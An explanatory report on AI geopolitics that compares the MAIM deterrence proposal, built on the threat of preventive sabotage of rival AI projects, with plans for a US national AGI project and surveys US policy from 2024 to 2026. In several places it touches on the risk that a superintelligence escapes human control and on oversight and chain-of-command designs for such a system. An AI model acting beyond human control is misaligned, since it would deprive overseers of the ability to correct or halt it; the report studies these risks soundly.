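# Mutual assured AI malfunction versus an American bid for AI dominance

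## The two strategies and the ideas behind them

Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed form of deterrence in which great powers would hold back from seeking sole control of superintelligent AI because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed it as an alternative to a policy that already had supporters in Washington, under which the United States would race to build the most capable AI first and open a lead that China could not close. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers.

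On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security side of relations with China, submitted its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to artificial general intelligence, and all twelve commissioners voted for the report. This was the proposal that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most directly addressed four months later, when they argued that such a project would invite attack.

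Both camps expect AI to shift the balance of power, treat China as the main competitor, and worry about how close it is. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed a national project to his colleagues, sees the narrow gap as a reason to start one. He told Axios (2025) that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had moved further ahead than they thought. Hendrycks doubts that such a project would work, for the same reason. He told Lawfare, a national security publication, that neither country can count on a substantial lead, which makes simply racing ahead a less robust plan.

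### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly all of them. The difference is one of degree, but it affects how large an advantage a country would gain. A country with AGI would have something like an enormous supply of competent engineers, analysts and hackers, and a rival without it would fall behind. Superintelligence might give a country weapons and defences that nobody elsewhere could understand, let alone copy.

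Superintelligence could follow soon after AGI. If AI systems become good enough to do AI research without human help, they can design their own successors, which then design better ones. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an intelligence recursion. A programme to build AGI might therefore produce superintelligence without anyone in government separately deciding to build it.

The commission defines AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, and adds that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The definition is the ordinary one, but the addition comes close to describing superintelligence. The race to AGI that the commissioners ask for is therefore more like the race to superintelligence that Hendrycks and colleagues warn against than the labels suggest.

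### The original Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, ran from 1942 to 1946. The US Army Corps of Engineers managed it, with a weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium production at Hanford in Washington state. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to put peak employment at 125,310; other accounts give about 130,000. Twenty-two months before that peak, the project was little more than theory on paper. Many workers quit or lost their jobs, and Wellerstein estimates that half a million people, about one American in 250, worked on the bomb before August 1945. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) puts the cost up to the end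 of 1946 at $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. In its peak year the project took 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product and 1 per cent of federal spending.

The physicists at Los Alamos, a couple of thousand at most, were a small part of the Manhattan Project. More than 80 per cent of the money went on building and running the plants that made the uranium and plutonium. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that when the secret came out in August 1945, Americans learned of an operation comparable to the country's car industry in plant, payroll and workforce. The government had kept all this from most of Congress, and War Department officials discouraged members who asked questions. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the project what amounted to unlimited funding. Soviet spies infiltrated the project despite the secrecy.

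Part of the dispute is how well the Manhattan Project analogy applies to AGI. The Congressional Research Service, writing about energy research rather than AI, found that the project benefited from having a single clear goal and the government as its only customer. AGI fits neither condition very well, since companies are already developing AI for paying customers and there is no agreed test for when AGI has been achieved. The Manhattan Project also took place during a world war, against enemies who had no practical means of bombing its facilities in Tennessee. Hendrycks and colleagues think a modern version would have neither the original's secrecy nor its distance from enemies.

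### Deterrence, prevention and the second strike

To deter an adversary is to persuade it that an action would bring more harm and risk than benefit. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), a scholarly article on denial strategies, credits the political scientist Glenn Snyder with the standard division of deterrence into two kinds. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation that would hurt the adversary more than the action would benefit it. Deterrence by denial persuades the adversary that the action would fail. The Royal Australian Navy's *Deterrence by Denial* (2025) quotes a 1960 definition of denial as the ability to deny an opponent "any gains from the move which is to be deterred". Nuclear punishment has usually meant a threat to cities and industry, while an army that can hold a border against invasion deters by denial. Governments have relied mostly on punishment, according to the Atlantic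 Council, a Washington think tank.

An example with invented numbers shows how deterrence by punishment differs from deterrence by denial. Suppose a state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100 and must spend 20 to try. The attempt is worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40, so the state goes ahead. A rival could deter it by threatening a punishment that inflicts a loss of 50 whether or not the state wins, which lowers the value of the attempt to −10. The rival could also deter it by threatening to sabotage the attempt and cut the chance of success to 10 per cent, which makes the attempt worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10. If the prize is worth 1,000, neither threat is enough, and deterrence by denial would require pushing the chance of success below 2 per cent. Control of superintelligence may be the largest prize any state has ever pursued, so a threat of sabotage would have to make success very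 unlikely to deter on its own.

MAIM deters mainly by denial, meaning that a rival threatens to stop the project from working. Its name copies mutual assured destruction, which rests on punishment. MAIM also involves some punishment, because wrecked data centres are expensive and an exchange of sabotage could escalate.

An attack on another state's AI project would in most cases be preventive, meaning that it would aim to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack is made against an enemy that is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, when Israel believed that its neighbours were about to go to war. The distinction matters in law and politics because states have a much better claim to self-defence when the threat is imminent. It also matters in planning, because a state acting preventively has months or years to choose its moment.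 Writers on AI do not always make this distinction, and Hendrycks and colleagues sometimes call an attack "preemptive" when the project is still years from producing anything dangerous. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a short summary of their paper, uses the better term, "preventive sabotage".

Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, is the situation in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Each has a secure second strike, meaning enough weapons in submarines, on mobile launchers or in hardened silos that no first strike could eliminate them all. Neither side can then gain by attacking first. This makes each side's safety depend on its own vulnerability. If a state found a way to track every enemy submarine or shoot down every missile, it would appear to the other side to be preparing an attack, even if it had acted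 from fear. Superintelligence alarms strategists partly because it might provide such means.

MAD deters states from using weapons that both sides already have, and a state that suffers a nuclear attack will know it. MAIM differs in an important way, because it would have to deter states from building an AI system, at a stage when outsiders may not be able to tell how far the work has got.

### Four strategies, according to Hendrycks and colleagues

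In *Superintelligence Strategy* the three authors sort the available policies into four.

Under a hands-off strategy, the government puts no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. It requires no tests for dangerous capabilities and lets companies sell chips to any buyer and publish their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone who has them run a trained model. Supporters fear that rules would slow American companies and let China win. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the strategy as security policy because it does nothing to keep dangerous capabilities away from adversaries or terrorists.

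A moratorium would halt AI development, either immediately or when tests show that a model has a hazardous ability such as hacking. One objection is that armed forces want those very abilities. Another is that states can't reliably check whether others have stopped, so each would suspect the rest of continuing in secret and would continue itself.

The monopoly strategy would concentrate advanced AI in one project. An international consortium could run it, like CERN, the European physics laboratory, but policymakers have shown less interest in that version than in a national one. Hendrycks and colleagues class the commission's proposal as a national project. They picture the government steering AI chips into a compound in the American desert, where top researchers would try to build superintelligence and so gain power over every other state. They argue that China would act before the project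 could succeed.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes what it calls a multipolar strategy, in which several great powers would continue developing AI and the threat of sabotage would keep any one of them from bidding for sole control. The strategy also aims to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to make the United States more competitive, for example in chip manufacturing and the military use of AI.

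This four-way division of the debate is useful but somewhat loaded, as one might expect, since Hendrycks and colleagues recommend one of the four strategies. They criticise a voluntary moratorium, but MAIM, if it worked, would itself amount to a moratorium on superintelligence projects, enforced by the threat of sabotage. Many policies also fall between the hands-off and monopoly strategies. A government could fund AI research, guard its laboratories against spies and restrict chip exports to stay ahead without seeking to rule the world. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several of these measures themselves.

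### Being ahead, being dominant and holding a monopoly

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three different aims as one. The most modest is to be ahead, which means having better AI than anyone else at a given moment. The leader has to keep working to stay ahead, because rivals can still catch up through research or theft.

Dominance is a lead so large that no rival can contest it. Hendrycks and colleagues write of "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could expect to prevail in any contest below the nuclear level, such as conventional war or cyberwar. But its rivals would keep the ability to launch a nuclear second strike. They could still destroy its cities if it pushed them too far, which would limit what it could safely demand.

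A strategic monopoly would remove the limit. The state that held one could dictate terms to all others, including those with nuclear weapons, so it would need a way to defeat their deterrents. That requires far more than having the best AI, or even being the only country with superintelligence. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

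The commission's written recommendation asks for the first of these. Its stated goal is "U.S. AGI leadership", and it does not mention a monopoly. Kuiken told Axios that the United States had to be the first mover, and he imagined contracts with AI companies like those with industry for the atomic bomb and the moon landings. Hendrycks and colleagues added the desert compound and the drive for world power, and to that extent they are attacking a more extreme proposal than the commission's.

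They have some excuse, because a programme that built what the commission defines as AGI, machines better than the best human minds at everything, would give its owner much more than a lead. When asked about the danger that people might lose control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged that there were risks but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. His answer treats the matter as a question of who gets AGI. Other advocates are more open about the stakes. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government might secure such an effort and take part in it, describes superintelligence as a technology that could give "an unmatched strategic advantage" to whoever builds and controls it.

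Officials in Beijing would have to judge an American programme largely by what they could observe, such as chip purchases, new power lines and the movements of well-known researchers. These would look much the same until quite late, whichever of the three aims Washington was pursuing.

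## What a national AGI project would consist of

The most developed plans for a national AGI project come from outside government. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, published a 165-page essay called *Situational Awareness*. Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called it a useful synthesis of what senior people in Silicon Valley were saying, but warned that much of it was speculation. One chapter, *IV. The Project*, forecasts that a frightening demonstration of AI, or proof that China has infiltrated the American laboratories, will push Washington to start a government project by about 2027 or 2028. Ten months later Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, which advises on AI and national security, published a more detailed design, *America's Superintelligence Project*. They spent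 a year on it and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory researchers, intelligence officers and special forces veterans.

### Who would own it and who would pay

The government could nationalise the work, owning the laboratory and employing the researchers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyses such a scenario, in which AGI development is under direct federal control. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls for nationalisation because he thinks a technology this dangerous should not be in the hands of oligarchs, which is a different motive from beating China. Alternatively, the leading companies could merge their AGI work into a consortium with the government. Or they could stay separate and build what the government ordered, as military contractors do.

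Aschenbrenner's version combines contracting with a consortium. He expects the AI companies to merge more or less voluntarily and form a joint venture with the cloud computing companies and the government. The government would deal with the venture much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Aschenbrenner admits that this would give private companies an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction. American companies make components for nuclear weapons, but they can never legally hold a finished one.

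Gladstone also wants a public-private partnership, supervised by the Department of Energy because of its experience with supercomputers, large infrastructure and nuclear security. The department already runs the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists whom Gladstone interviewed, some of them serving officials, thought the government would do a poor job of running the project day to day. The AI companies would therefore build the AI, while the government closely supervised security, whether the AI stays under control, and whether the chain of command is sound.

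Who pays for the project depends largely on who owns it. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars. Gladstone doubts that Congress would fund the whole project before AI had shown alarming abilities, and thinks that by then it would be too late to start the project securely. It would instead let private investors keep paying to improve the AI, in return for a share of the profits from any model that the project can safely sell. Investors have little reason to fund security, control and oversight, so the government would pay for those, ideally with money that does not expire at the end of each fiscal year.

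### Chips, power and people

Aschenbrenner imagines the economy on a wartime footing, making hundreds of millions of AI chips for a trillion-dollar computing cluster, while a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site. Gladstone uses smaller numbers and examines the supply chain more closely. It thinks gas turbines could supply 3 to 5 gigawatts to one site, enough for two or three million American homes. Department of Energy officials had said in December 2024 that supplying more than 1 gigawatt to a single site was impossible within a couple of years.

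Chips are a more awkward problem. Gladstone estimates that the Arizona factory of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, could produce the equivalent of 11.5 million Nvidia H100s a year if it made nothing else. The H100 is an AI chip that analysts use as a standard unit. But the chips then need packaging, which joins them to memory and power, and almost all of TSMC's packaging capacity was in Taiwan when Gladstone wrote. A national project could therefore still depend on Taiwan, which China claims, even if it owned every data centre in America.

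Researchers may be the hardest resource for the project to secure. A senior researcher at a leading American laboratory told Gladstone that well over half of the researchers at such laboratories were born abroad, and that a fairly high portion were Chinese nationals. Aschenbrenner wants extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on researchers' freedom to leave. Gladstone would use private background checks because government clearances take too long. Under either plan, the project would have to turn away a good part of the workforce that makes the American lead possible, or persuade them to live under surveillance.

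### Who would command it, and to do what

Aschenbrenner thinks it would be absurd for a company's chief executive to have sole command of superintelligence. He wants it under the same constitutional authority as the armed forces, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, since not even the vice-president knew of the original Manhattan Project. Gladstone starts from the nuclear chain of command but leaves much of the design open, including how many people would have to approve a major decision and how to check the instructions given to a superintelligence. Those instructions could be anything, whereas the operators of a nuclear weapon choose little more than a target and whether to launch. Gladstone is firmer about oversight, saying that the overseers should talk directly to the researchers and that someone must have the power to halt the work.

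Aschenbrenner's project would develop AGI, set perhaps a hundred million copies to work on AI research, and so reach superintelligence. It would then use superintelligence to defend against new kinds of hacking, biological weapons and drone attacks on the American nuclear deterrent, and to re-equip the armed forces. Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO allies would join a pact modelled on the Quebec Agreement, under which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Other countries would give up their own superintelligence projects in return for peaceful benefits and a promise that the coalition would not use superintelligence offensively against them. The United States would enforce this if necessary. This plan is much closer to a strategic monopoly than the "leadership" the commission asked for, though Aschenbrenner presents it as defence.

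Gladstone's objective is to establish a large lead over China and keep it. The United States would first act to delay China's progress, then secure its own laboratories, and only then push ahead, because without that security China would soon obtain any American advance. As long as nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the project would build the narrowest tools that could give a lasting advantage. (The published version blacks out what these are.) Gladstone insists that any version of the project needs offensive operations from the start, including operations to degrade Chinese AI projects. The United States would use the sabotage on which MAIM relies, but one-sidedly, to widen its lead.

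### How large a training run could it fund?

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated that a US national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. They wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Their estimate assumes that the government starts the project, that the project pools private computing power, and that investment reaches the share of GDP once spent on the Manhattan Project or on NASA in the Apollo years. The run would use about 10,000 times the computation that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and 500 times that of the largest model at the time of the estimate. An earlier Epoch study had projected runs of roughly this size at the end of the decade.

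One of their two calculations starts from money. Suppose the project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80 per cent of it on hardware, and that a dollar buys 30 per cent more computing power each year. An H100 gave 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar. The run lasts 100 days, the chips do useful work at 40 per cent of their maximum rate, and a switch to less precise arithmetic doubles their speed:

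0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

The other calculation extrapolates Nvidia's sales to American customers to the equivalent of 27 million H100s, which gives about 3 × 10²⁹. The headline figure lies between the two estimates.

The $244 billion figure is 0.8 per cent of GDP, the share that NASA's budget reached at its peak. The Manhattan Project's share was half that, and the Apollo programme alone also took half, according to the Congressional Research Service. With a budget at the Manhattan Project's share, the calculation above would give a training run of about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, still some 150 times the largest run of mid-2025.

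The full cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants of over 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build, but Berg and Ho point out that companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could claim that capacity under the Defense Production Act, which gives federal orders priority. Berg and Ho also warn that a war over Taiwan might prompt the project and cut off its chip supply at the same time, that heavy buying would push up prices, and that developers need time for smaller trial runs before they risk a huge one, however much money they have.

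### The Manhattan Project's budget beside private spending

The Manhattan Project's spending peaked at 0.4 per cent of GDP. Berg and Ho put that share at about $122 billion in mid-2025, which implies a GDP of $30.5 trillion. The Bureau of Economic Analysis reported in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) that current-dollar GDP was growing at an annual rate of 6.2 per cent. If growth has averaged about 6 per cent since mid-2025, GDP is now close to $33 trillion, and 0.4 per cent of it is roughly $130 billion a year.

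*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists how much the four largest builders of data centres expect to spend on capital projects in 2026. The last column divides each figure by $130 billion.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Multiple of a peak Manhattan Project year |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 1.7 |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | 1.5–1.6 |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 1.3 |
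| Meta | $135–145 billion | 1.0–1.1 |
| Together | $720–740 billion | 5.5–5.7 |

Each of these companies, including Meta, plans to spend a larger share of GDP this year than the Manhattan Project did at its peak, which is a recent development. When Aschenbrenner made the comparison, the project's peak share of 0.4 per cent of GDP came to about $100 billion. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, noted that this roughly matched the yearly investment pledged to Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture.

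The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' relevant spending, because the total includes warehouses and data centres abroad, and much of the computing power serves customers instead of training new models. Even so, an appropriation matching the Manhattan Project's peak year would add only about 18 per cent to what the four companies already spend. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and the analogy is misleading at least on funding. In 1942 no company was going to build an atomic bomb unless the government paid. Companies are already funding AI development themselves, so the case for a state project has to rest on something other than money.

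### What the state would add, and what it would cost

The state could bring together chips that the four companies do not share. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American computing power would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have, even with no new power plants. The computation used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so this increase would equal roughly a year of progress.

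The state also has legal powers that companies lack. It could permit a merger that antitrust law would normally stop. It could put the project first in line for transformers and turbines, just as a top priority rating put the Manhattan Project first in line for steel and copper. Gladstone wants exemptions from environmental review and limits on lawsuits, though a White House official warned its researchers that such exemptions can be hard to defend in court. Only the state can lawfully run intelligence operations against a rival.

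Aschenbrenner values secrecy most among the benefits of a government project. He considers security alone sufficient reason for one, because he doubts that any private company could withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence. However, everyone Gladstone consulted agreed that the project's energy use would reveal it, so the state could hide the project's methods and model weights but not its existence.

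These benefits also conflict. Pooling is quick only if the project uses existing data centres, but the teams Gladstone knew to be studying the matter had provisionally concluded that nobody could retrofit one to the necessary standard of security. A secure project would therefore have to begin with new buildings. If the move, the vetting and the merger of several rival companies together took a year, they would cancel out the year gained by pooling.

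Aschenbrenner expects the US government to be late and clumsy, as he says it was with the atomic bomb. After Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. The British concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored their report for months, and the full effort didn't begin until December. Aschenbrenner still prefers a government project, partly because a single project could stop for three months to check that a model was safe without a domestic competitor overtaking it.

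### One project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether to merge the companies' efforts at all. It agrees that one project would reduce racing among Western companies, but thinks regulation could achieve some of the same reduction. Competition also has benefits, since rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

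A national project could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooled computing power might lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to pause at the dangerous moment. But China might respond by centralising its own effort or blockading Taiwan, and a project that politicians had promoted as a race against China would be hard to slow down. The risk of theft could also rise or fall. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also be a more valuable target and might be attacked earlier. Forethought suspects that centralising would do more to prevent theft by weaker actors than by China, which has the means and would have a stronger motive.

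It tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. No rival would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI, and the project would be closely bound to the government. Aschenbrenner fears a coup too, but by a chief executive, and he trusts the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders to restrain the state. His argument is weakened by his own remark that a chief executive would not need the cooperation of his staff, because AI would by then have replaced most of them. The same would be true of whoever ran the government's project, so the refusal of orders would be less of a check on that person's power.

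The risk of accidents is a better argument for a single project. Suppose, for illustration, that each project has an independent 5 per cent chance of building a superintelligence that nobody can control. With four projects, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. Real projects would share methods and make some of the same mistakes, which would narrow the gap in risk between one project and four. A single project in a hurry might also well be more dangerous than any one of four under good regulation.

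Forethought also disputes the claim, central to Aschenbrenner's chapter, that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, the market can support two. Regulators could keep a leader from pulling too far ahead by making it sell access to its models cheaply. And the government can get involved through contracts without creating a single project. Forethought sketches a compromise in which a central project would do only the initial training and safety tests, then be required to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Forethought has since looked at a wider alternative in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

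## What Washington has said and done, from 2024 to 2026

No White House order or memorandum from 2025 or 2026 set up a national AGI project like the ones Aschenbrenner and Gladstone designed. The clearest official request for one came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which cannot spend money or give orders. The White House has generally used grander words than the commission ("dominance", "supremacy", "overmatch") to describe more ordinary measures, such as cutting regulation, promoting exports and buying AI for the armed forces.

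### The commission's request

In November 2024, the commissioners put an AGI programme first in a list of 32 recommendations, six of them about competition with China in emerging technology, as MeriTalk reported. They asked Congress to "establish and fund" a programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. They did not specify a budget, a site or who would run it, but they added two practical provisions.

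One was "broad multiyear contracting authority" for deals with AI, cloud and data centre companies (as quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). Federal agencies can usually commit only money that Congress has already approved, so a company that spends three years building a data centre for the government risks losing its customer halfway through. A multiyear contract shifts much of that risk to the taxpayer.

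The other provision would have the Secretary of Defense give projects in the "AI ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of two priority grades for defence orders, according to eWeek's *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems*. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before ordinary military orders, and those before commercial ones. But "AI ecosystem" is a broad phrase, and a DX rating is valuable because few projects have one. If every chip factory and data centre in the country had one, they would again compete with each other for scarce goods.

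The commission's stated aim was a lead, but Kuiken told a hearing that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage". If he is right, the United States reaching AGI first would put China at the same disadvantage, and Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that an American programme to stay ahead was intended to keep China behind for good.

A year later the commission's emphasis had moved from racing ahead to making the existing restrictions on rivals work. Its top recommendation in November 2025 was to bring export controls and economic sanctions under one body. Leland Miller, a commissioner, told Breaking Defense (2025) that agencies had been setting their own priorities without coordination, and that these controls should be more than "a throw in in a trade negotiation". The commission's *2025 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* (2025)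 would give the new body enforcement powers like those the Treasury has over sanctions, and have it report to a single cabinet official or to the president.

### The evidence for a Chinese race

On the day the commission published its 2024 recommendations, Jacob Helberg, another of its members, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of this and reported in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that he found none in the commission's own volume. The volume has 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it.

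The commissioners did document China's ambition in technology generally, and SpaceNews highlighted their account of state-led investment and "techno-nationalist" strategies. Lovely argues that wanting a world-leading AI industry is different from trying to build AGI. He cites the Chinese government's 2017 AI development plan, the usual source for the claim that China means to lead the world by 2030. The plan aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which Lovely puts at about $190 billion in 2024 dollars. The data company Statista was forecasting a Chinese AI market of $155 billion by that year and an American one of $224 billion. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but a target so close to a market forecast looks like industrial policy, since a government expecting to own the most powerful technology in history would presumably have aimed higher.

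The plan is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024, in either direction, because it came out five years before ChatGPT, when few governments took AGI seriously. Lovely does not discuss this limit to the argument, but he also does not claim that China was holding back. He argues that a commission asking for a wartime effort should have shown why one was needed, and he seems to be right about that.

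Lovely also lists technical errors, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and a sentence that calls OpenAI a model. These are embarrassing, but they don't show that the claims about Beijing are wrong. His comparison to the "missile gap" is more relevant. In the late 1950s American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, which helped to justify a large military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while the United States had dozens.

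Kuiken's position is that Americans should assume China could surprise them, even without evidence of a Chinese programme. That makes it hard to refute, but the same reasoning would justify a crash programme in any technology where a surprise was possible.

### "Dominance" in the first half of 2025

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, on 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office. The title uses the word "leadership", but the stated policy is to sustain and enhance "America's global AI dominance". The order defines neither term. Trump told officials to review and undo AI policies left over from the Biden administration, and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The order provided no new money. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House,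 2025), he said this one had revoked his predecessor's attempt "to paralyze this industry".

The AI Action Plan followed on 23 July 2025. In a statement at the front, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which, taken literally, is dominance in the strict sense. The plan's contents are milder. Its three pillars, according to the 2026 White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, are accelerating innovation, building American AI infrastructure and leading in international AI diplomacy.

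The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), an order that Trump signed the same day, gives a better idea of what his officials meant by "dominance". It set up a national effort to sell complete packages of American AI abroad. It said the United States should lead in developing the most advanced systems and also get its technology, standards and governance models adopted worldwide, to strengthen relations with allies and "secure our continued technological dominance". This is dominance like the dollar's. Other countries use the American product and Washington gains influence from their dependence on it, but they remain free, at some cost, to use something else.

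An export policy doesn't rule out a monopoly strategy, because a government could sell older models abroad while keeping the strongest at home. But a government seeking a strategic monopoly would have little reason to spread its best AI around the world, and the order has no provision for companies to hold anything back for the state.

### The Genesis Mission

The White House has come closest to the commission's language in the order of 24 November 2025 that launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to use AI in scientific research. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order: Launching the Genesis Mission*, describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The comparison suits the department, which inherited laboratories that began in the Manhattan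 Project.

Trump ordered a computing platform for scientists, the American Science and Security Platform. It would connect the national laboratories' supercomputers to the federal government's scientific data, said to be the largest collection in the world. Researchers would use the data to train models for particular fields, and would use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate parts of their work. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls the system a "closed-loop" experimentation platform. In a closed loop for new materials, for example, a model might propose a thousand alloys, a simulation would rule out most of them, and a robotic laboratory would make and test the rest. The measurements would go back into the model before the next round.

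Trump gave the Secretary of Energy a timetable:

| Due date | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific and technical challenges for the platform |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify the computers and networks available |
| 24 March 2026 | Identify the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| 22 July 2026 | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments |
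| 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 | Send the president the first annual report |

The challenges had to span fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy, critical materials and semiconductors.

The order provided no money. It repeatedly makes action depend on available appropriations, whereas the Manhattan Project had virtually unlimited funding from 1944. Critics say that much of the funding has come from other science programmes that the administration had cut, forcing researchers to move into subjects it favours. They also complain that applicants had six weeks to write proposals, and that nobody peer-reviewed them.

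The most tangible products have been computers and research tools, several of them unfinished. Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois is working with Nvidia and Oracle on two AI supercomputers. Oak Ridge expected one new machine, Lux, in 2026 and a larger one, Discovery, in 2028. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory is building a simulation of its main fusion experiment detailed enough to stand in for the real machine (a "digital twin"), and a computing system to run such simulations faster. These are respectable projects for a science agency, and Discovery's date suggests a normal procurement schedule rather than wartime urgency.

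Some of this would have happened under another name. Tech Policy Press noted the resemblance to a 2024 Biden administration initiative at the same department, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology.

Genesis is therefore not a project to build superintelligence. The order mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It calls for "domain-specific" models, such as one for materials and another for biology, whereas a superintelligence would by definition be general. Private companies take part through research agreements and keep their own laboratories, chips and staff. There is no chain of command for a dangerous system because nobody planned to build such a system. The Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, presented the mission as a way to put America ahead, saying it would make the country "the global leader in artificial intelligence", CIO Dive reported.

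Still, a foreign intelligence analyst would have some reason for suspicion. The order promises "dramatic acceleration in AI development", requires a platform capable of large-scale model training, and lists semiconductors among its subjects. It also calls for strict vetting of users and compliance with classification rules. A later president could build on this. The analyst would have to weigh these passages against the project's scale and the fact that frontier AI development remained in the companies' data centres.

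### "Supremacy", and a fight with the states

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which looked back on his January order and said the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". "Supremacy" is the strongest word in any of these documents. The policy clause returned to "global AI dominance", to be achieved "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework".

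The order is directed at US states, and the word "China" does not appear in it. Trump gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the state laws it considered onerous, and states on the list could lose access to some federal broadband money. Trump also asked two regulators to consider federal rules or interpretations that would override state ones, and asked White House advisers to draft a law for Congress that would do the same. The draft was to leave some state powers in place, including those over child protection and the states' own purchases of AI.

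Trump argued that companies need freedom from regulation to win, and that fifty sets of rules would slow them down. This is an argument about how to stay ahead in a commercial race. It also seems inconsistent with his announcement on 8 December, three days before he signed the order, that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, an improved version of the H100, to approved customers in China. A government determined to keep its main rival from ever catching up would have been unlikely to allow those sales.

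### June 2026: security without licensing

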